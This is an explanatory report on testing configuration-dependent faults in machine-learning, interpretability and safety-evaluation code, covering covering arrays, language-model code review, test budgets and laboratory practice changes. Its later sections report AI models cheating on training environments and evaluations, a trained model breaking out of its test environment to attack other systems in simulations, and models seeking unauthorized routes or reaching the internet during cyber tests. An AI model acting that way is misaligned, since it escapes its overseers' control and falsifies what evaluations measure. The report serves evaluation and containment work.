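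If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, any change in score after an episode is altered proves that the code had access to the altered information. A grader that is itself a language model may change its verdict by chance. Redwood Research expects that a program could still detect differences larger than this chance variation, which a tester can measure by scoring unaltered episodes twice.

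Whether that works depends on how common the exposure is. Suppose a grader reverses 3% of its verdicts when it scores the same attempt again. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning and the alteration changes half of those verdicts, about 70 of 1,000 verdicts will change instead of 30, which is far too many to be chance. If only 0.01% of episodes are exposed, 10,000 episodes would add at most one change to about 300 random ones, too few for the test to detect. Testing each type of task separately would help if the exposure is concentrated in a few of them, as it was in the 8% case.

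The alteration also has to be one that would change the grader's score. Swapping a few harmless words might leave the score unchanged even if the grader reads everything, so inserting an admission of cheating would be a better test. A more direct test, which doesn't depend on the grader's reaction, would put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the reward code's input.

Even a perfect result would not show that training does not affect the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes reason in the answer. Grading the answers could then shape the reasoning indirectly, although the reward code never receives it.

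### Code review by language models

A reviewer can find a fault by reading the code, without running the configuration that triggers it. In Anthropic's trial on the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved the way several systems worked together, so the edited code alone would not have fully explained it. Anthropic has since begun giving its review tool access to more repositories.

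This result comes from one bug that Anthropic already knew about. The account omits how many attempts each model had and how often the models raise false alarms. Opus 4.7, the better reviewer, came out three weeks after the faulty change, so it may not have been available when the change was made.

Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) studied configuration-dependent faults more systematically in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*. They used a language model to generate 5,000 short pieces of C code with build-time options, and compiled each under every combination of its options to get a complete list of the configurations that failed. They then asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to name those configurations. Of the configurations it named, 84.7% did fail, but it named only 52.1% of all those that failed.

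Much of the shortfall came from how the model reported its findings. When it described the failing configurations by a condition, such as "A is off and B is on", it covered 99.4% of them, compared with 29.5% when it listed them one by one. The prompt had asked for only a minimal set that the model was confident about, which probably discouraged complete lists. Testers who want to know when a fault occurs should therefore ask for the condition.

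A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, flagged all 190 faulty pieces of code in a smaller sample, but also 20 of the 167 sound ones, or 12%. About half of that sample was faulty. If only 10 in 1,000 code changes contained such a fault, the same error rates would produce 10 correct alarms and about 119 false ones. Real changes differ from short artificial examples, so the actual ratio of correct to false alarms could be better or worse.

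In a second experiment, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed 100 files from BusyBox, Apache and three other real programs, with access to the surrounding code. It found 90 of the 95 faults the researchers had inserted and four of the five historical ones. Every file contained a fault, so the experiment can't show how often the model would flag a file without one.

All of these faults stopped the code from compiling. A compiler always detects such a fault once someone picks the right configuration, so the models saved effort in choosing configurations but weren't needed to determine whether a fault was present. No controlled study appears to have tested language models on configuration-dependent faults that silently produce wrong results. Those could be much harder to detect, because the reviewer has to know what the program is meant to compute. In the GPT-2 script, for example, a reviewer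 would need to know that each prompt's positions should start from zero.

Code review can also miss an error that lies outside the code. The cyber tests that reached real organizations ran with an internet connection that should have been closed, and a reviewer who saw only the test's code might have found nothing wrong. When a language model wrote the code, a reviewer based on the same model may make the same mistake and miss the error, much as a reference implementation can share a bug with the program it checks.

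## Applying these methods to safety research code

Most of the detectors described so far check only the configuration on which they run, so a laboratory still has to choose which configurations to test. How many it can test depends mainly on how long each run takes and how much staff time each failure requires.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose an evaluation program has 30 on/off options that combine freely. They form 435 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of settings, for a total of 1,740. Eight runs can cover all 1,740, using the same construction as the six-run array. Each option is on in run 1 and in a different set of three of the other seven runs. There are 35 such sets, so eight runs can handle up to 35 options.

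The eight runs take 16 minutes if each uses a tiny model and takes two minutes, or 48 hours if each is a full evaluation that takes six hours. The table compares other plans using these hypothetical run times, with one run at a time.

| Plan | Runs | Tiny model | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every pair of settings | 8 | 16 minutes | 48 hours |
| Change one default at a time | 31 | 1 hour | 8 days |
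| Change each pair of defaults in a separate run | 435 | 15 hours | 109 days |
| Cover every triple | At most 33 | 1 hour | 8 days |
| Cover every pair, with two many-valued options | At least 60 | 2 hours | 15 days |
| Cover every triple, with two many-valued options | At least 120 | 4 hours | 30 days |

The figure of 33 comes from the panel of 34 switches that Kuhn and colleagues describe. An array for 34 options also works for 30, because deleting four columns keeps every combination among the remaining columns.

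The last two rows replace two of the on/off options with a choice of ten batch sizes and a choice of six inference backends. Each of the 60 combinations of batch size and backend needs its own run, so testing all pairs takes at least 60 runs. Combining these two options with any on/off option gives 120 triples, which also need separate runs. Sorting the batch sizes into three groups would lower the minimum for pairs to 18 runs, but it would miss a fault that affects only some sizes within a group.

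PyTorch's developers offer the 435-run plan in a tool called ConfigFuzzer. According to *torch / _inductor / fuzzer.py*, the tool can try every combination of *n* compiler settings, or flip settings at random and narrow down any failure. The 435-run plan needs far more runs than the eight-run array, but each run changes only two defaults, so a failure identifies the two settings involved. After a failure in the eight-run array, a tester might need about ten more runs to find the responsible pair by repeatedly halving the list of candidate settings. That takes 20 minutes on the tiny model but 60 hours on the full evaluation, which is longer than the eight-run test itself.

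Staff time can cost more than either. Wen and colleagues cite a study which found that diagnosing a serious failure on one company's training platform took 34.7 hours on average. Building the test system also takes staff time, which came to eight person-months for JHipster.

The full evaluation also has a weaker oracle, because its eight configurations may legitimately score differently. On the tiny model, a tester can compare each run's activations with those from a slow, simple reference run that uses the same analysis choices. The eight runs and their references would take about half an hour if the references are equally fast. The tester could then use 42 of the 48 hours to run seven full evaluations, one with the planned configuration and six with variants that each change one analysis choice, such as the judge's prompt.

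### What a tiny model can reveal

Wen and colleagues' checks of Amazon's training software give some idea of what small tests can find. One check trains only a model's first layers, enough to include every layer type, for a single step. It changes one setting of the standard recipe at a time and also tries a few combinations. Other checks cover separate stages, such as preparing the data or saving the model. The table shows which part of the process first found each of the 61 problems.

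| Part of the process | Problems found first | Of which silent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of separate stages | 26 | 23 |
| One training step on a few layers | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code or a dry run | 4 | 2 |
| Full training runs | 21 | 1 |

The team found many problems in full runs but almost no silent ones. Silent faults may still be common at full scale, because the team judged full runs only by whether they followed the recipe and trained stably, so a run could pass even if it silently trained the wrong model.

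Small tests work well for catching errors in how work is divided among processors. When the software split the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash among eight GPUs, some weights received eight times their correct gradient because the program added up the GPUs' results twice. A short run with a small model can reveal that error, provided it uses several GPUs.

A small test can still miss a fault if its other settings are unrealistic. In another case, the optimizer stored weights in a 16-bit format and used a learning rate of 0.000005. For weights near 0.02, neighboring numbers in that format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000005 rounds back to the old value. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in one step, 92% stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. A quick test with a learning rate of 0.001 would have changed the weights and passed.

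Nine of the 61 problems depended on the length of the text, and all nine first appeared in full training runs. One model ran out of memory on data with a sequence of 67,877 tokens. Some of these failures can be reproduced on a smaller system once the cause is known. The team reproduced an out-of-memory error from an eight-node run on a single node in about three minutes by using long enough texts. Other failures, such as programs hanging while they wait for another machine, may appear only with several machines.

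Array size can matter too. The PyTorch fault on Apple chips appeared only when a calculation exceeded the range of a 32-bit index, and a tiny model would need a much larger batch to reach that limit. A tiny model also can't stand in for a specific model's behavior. Yi's large drop on XSTest at higher precision didn't occur in the other two models in that experiment.

Mathematical proof can cover some cases that are too large to run. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), *TrainVerify* shrinks the arrays in a distributed training plan so that it can verify plans for the largest models. It checks how the plan divides the work, so it wouldn't find a wrong prompt template or a faulty scoring rule.

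### Listing the options

A covering array tests only the options researchers list, and they can easily leave some out. ConfigFuzzer reads its list from PyTorch's own register of compiler settings, which records each setting's default and type. But PyTorch leaves about 40 settings at their defaults during fuzzing. Some depend on the computer, such as the version of NVIDIA's CUDA software. Others take too long to test, have descriptions too vague for the tool to choose sensible values, or are known to cause failures. These exclusions are practical, but passing tests don't show whether the code works when these settings change.

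Most research code has no such register. For *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) had to assemble a list of text-generation settings for Hugging Face's library from the documentation, the source code and trial runs. They reduced each numerical setting to a few values and wrote down which settings could be combined. The resulting model of the settings has 96 elements and about 9.4 trillion valid configurations, even though it fixes the batch size and number format.

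Other options lie outside the program. A workable inventory records where each one is set and how to find the value actually in force:

| Where the option is set | Example | How to find its value |
|---|---|---|
| Command line or configuration file | Prompt template | Save the final settings after the program has combined all sources |
| Automatic choice by the software | How an engine divides long prompts | Read the start-up log |
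| Installed libraries | Version of `transformers` | Record the versions inside the running job |
| Hardware | Type of GPU | Query the device when the job starts |
| Outside partner's environment | Internet access | Try to connect from inside the test environment |

Settings that an inference engine chooses automatically are easy to overlook. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) compared two engines that decide how to process long prompts based on the hardware and the maximum text length. A researcher could therefore run the same command on two machines and get different configurations. The paper recommends checking the setting in the start-up log instead of relying on the command.

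Library versions belong on the list because they often cause problems. Ma and colleagues found that managing versions and dependencies, or adjusting distributed features, interfaces and communication, could resolve over 60% of the distributed-training issues they studied. In Wen and colleagues' study, 27 of the 61 problems came from libraries that the training framework depended on.

Library versions can also differ between runs that are meant to compare something else. *AuditKIT* (2026) asked models one factual question in five languages through several inference routes and required four correct answers to pass. Tiny Aya Fire failed with three correct answers when run directly in Hugging Face's library and passed with four in vLLM. The two routes used different versions of `transformers`, so the result doesn't show whether the engine or the version caused the difference. A difference of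 one answer is also weak evidence about the model's ability.

An option may matter for one model and not for another. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), switching the backend changed Llama 3.1 8B's score on a mathematics test by at most 0.22 percentage points when the batch size was four, but it changed the score of a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's output by 4.55 points. A researcher who had tested only Llama might have left the backend off the list.

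Even a complete record can be misleading if the program ignores an option, as COMET did with sparsemax. A test that changes each option once on the tiny model and checks for an effect would take about an hour for 30 options. The effect isn't always in the output, since an option such as a cache should change only speed.

The inventory also needs the rules for which settings can be combined, and these rules are worth testing. Wen and colleagues try settings that the documentation lists as unsupported and expect the software to reject them. If it runs anyway, it may produce a wrong result without warning.

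### Published tests of machine-learning settings

Researchers have applied combinatorial methods to machine-learning software, but rarely to find silent faults caused by settings. According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier work in deep learning used these methods to generate varied test inputs, for example by combining real-world distortions. *FairSense* (2025) uses covering arrays to choose settings for simulations of a system's long-term fairness. The paper states that twelve configurations cover every pair of settings for ten on/off options, although six are enough.

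In *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, Herbold and Haar (2020) came closer to searching for configuration-dependent bugs. They tested 72 algorithms from Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib on deliberately difficult data, such as all zeros or numbers near the largest a computer can store. For each algorithm, they changed one setting at a time. When some settings worked only together, they split the configurations into groups and varied the settings within each group.

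The tests exposed eleven new bugs, and testing only default settings could have missed six of them. One bug occurred in only one of 19 configurations of a clustering algorithm and used up the computer's memory. These results are good evidence for testing beyond the defaults but weaker evidence for testing combinations of settings, because changing one setting at a time was enough to expose all eleven bugs. The tests checked only for crashes, so they would have missed a wrong prediction.

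The tests took about 93 hours on a desktop computer, but 79 of those hours went to a single type of data set that revealed no bugs. The other tests were fast enough for developers to run regularly.

Herbold and Haar suggest pairwise testing as a possible improvement but caution that it would take longer to run. For a neural-network classifier with 18 settings, they give 33 configurations for changing one setting at a time, 1,101 for pairwise testing and about 45 million for testing every combination. The pairwise figure looks like the number of pairs of values to cover, not the number of runs. Eighteen settings form 153 pairs, and 45 million combinations imply about 2.7 values per setting, which gives 153 × 2.7² ≈ 1,100 pairs of values. Each run covers 153 of them, so a covering array would probably need only a few dozen runs. Pairwise testing would then take about as long as changing one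 setting at a time, the method they chose.

Zine and colleagues used covering arrays to test a modern language-model library. Two programs generated pairwise samples of 77 and 81 configurations, and the team added 96 random ones. They ran each of the 254 configurations ten times on each of three coding models, for 7,620 runs of 164 programming problems each. The study shows that pairwise samples are practical even with trillions of valid configurations.

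The study was designed to measure energy use, speed and accuracy, not to find bugs. One analysis excluded two configurations that solved no problems, on the grounds that nobody would use them in practice. A tester looking for faults would have examined those two first.

Another result shows why a sample that covers all pairs of settings doesn't isolate the effect of each pair. Zine and colleagues associate a temperature of 1.2 with lower accuracy under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Temperature can't change which token is most probable, so it should have no effect on greedy decoding. The difference may come from other settings in the same configurations. Some configurations labeled greedy also seem to have had random sampling switched on, in which case the label was wrong.

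ConfigFuzzer can detect silent faults if its user has it compare a compiled model's output with the uncompiled model's. PyTorch's file lists four pairs of settings and one set of four that are known to fail in combination. The list doesn't show which failures were silent or whether all four settings in the larger set are needed to cause the failure.

The most direct evidence comes from TTrace's sweep over combinations of parallelism settings, which found three new silent bugs. Jiang and colleagues used one machine with eight GPUs and don't report how many combinations they tried. Only one of the three bugs is listed under two kinds of parallelism. The result shows that a sweep with a good oracle can find real faults, but not that a covering array would find them more efficiently than changing one setting at a time.

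No published study appears to have run a covering array on interpretability or safety-evaluation code and counted the silent faults it found.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed

Anthropic's response to its training errors relied more on shared rules and review than on testing combinations. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge every environment that its automated review flagged. During the month-long freeze that began in April, the company introduced an agreed specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to be recertified before it could be used in training.

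The freeze led Anthropic to flag more than 10% of the environments in use and to reinstate them only after repairs. The company hasn't published a comparable figure for later environments, so outsiders can't tell how much the rate fell. Some flawed environments also stayed in training because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

One experiment supports removing bad environments. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. But the training set consisted entirely of such environments, which is much worse than a set in which about a tenth have various problems. The experiment also tested the effects of cheating, not of misconfigurations such as exposing a model's reasoning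 to the reward code.

After the internet incidents in July, Anthropic asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision before the evaluation begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look for unauthorized routes when it doesn't.
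- Monitor the model's actions and network traffic during the test.

Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains valid even if someone has misconfigured the network, which would make the claim about access false.

Testing the internet connection beforehand would probably have caught the error behind the July incidents, since any successful connection to the outside would have revealed it. Anthropic has not reported how many errors the new checks have caught. A connection test would also miss other kinds of errors, such as the one in AISI's Zero Energy test, which gave the models too much access at the start.

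OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes what evaluators should report. It defines a configuration as the "exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name". Reports should state the claim under test, the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness, the safeguards, and the budget of time, tokens and attempts. They should also explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks.

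The playbook gives two examples of why these details matter. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in an AISI cyber test by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes achieved by cheating. These examples show that a score can mislead when it is reported without its test conditions, but they don't show that evaluators who document their tests make fewer mistakes.

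OpenAI's list also omits some settings that can change a score, including library versions, the inference backend and the number format, so two laboratories could match on every item and still run different configurations. METR went further in one respect when it moved its tests to a new harness, because it evaluated models again instead of assuming that the old scores still applied.

### Testing more combinations or offering fewer

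A laboratory can also reduce the number of configurations that need testing by removing options or values. Removing half of the 30 on/off options would cut the number of possible configurations from about a billion to 32,768, but the smallest pairwise array would shrink only from eight runs to seven. The main benefit would be less work maintaining the inventory and diagnosing failures. Removing values from options that have many of them saves far more runs. With ten batch sizes, reducing six backends to two lowers the pairwise minimum from 60 runs to 20.

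Removing an option can also eliminate a fault. If the GPT-2 script always corrected its position numbers, no combination of settings could trigger the padding fault. The best options to remove are those that only make a wrong answer possible. Batching and fast attention are harder to give up because they save time. Researchers should keep options that are real analysis choices, such as the judge prompt, because with only one prompt they could not see how much the score depends on the prompt used.

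Removing an option creates a new danger if old scripts still set it and the program ignores the setting. The program should therefore reject unknown option names. This check takes little work, applies to every run and catches spelling mistakes. The program should also reject combinations of options known to fail, which is more reliable than listing them in the documentation.

Recording the full configuration of each run lets a laboratory work out which results a newly discovered fault affected, although it does not prevent errors by itself. It adds almost no time to a run, whereas repeating every six-hour evaluation could take months. Recording configurations and rejecting invalid combinations are therefore sensible first steps even for a small team, but neither can expose a fault in a combination that everyone considers valid.

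Testing is needed for those faults, and given the budget, it is better to do most of it on tiny models. Covering every pair of 30 options on a tiny model takes 16 minutes. A team could then choose ten options that affect the same calculation, such as those for padding, positions and precision, and cover every triple in 12 runs, or 24 minutes. Liu and colleagues likewise call for rigorous testing of whether settings in inference engines work together, after finding cases such as DeepSpeed failing to split a model under tensor parallelism. For most laboratories, the main constraint will probably be the staff time needed to build a trustworthy check and investigate what it finds.
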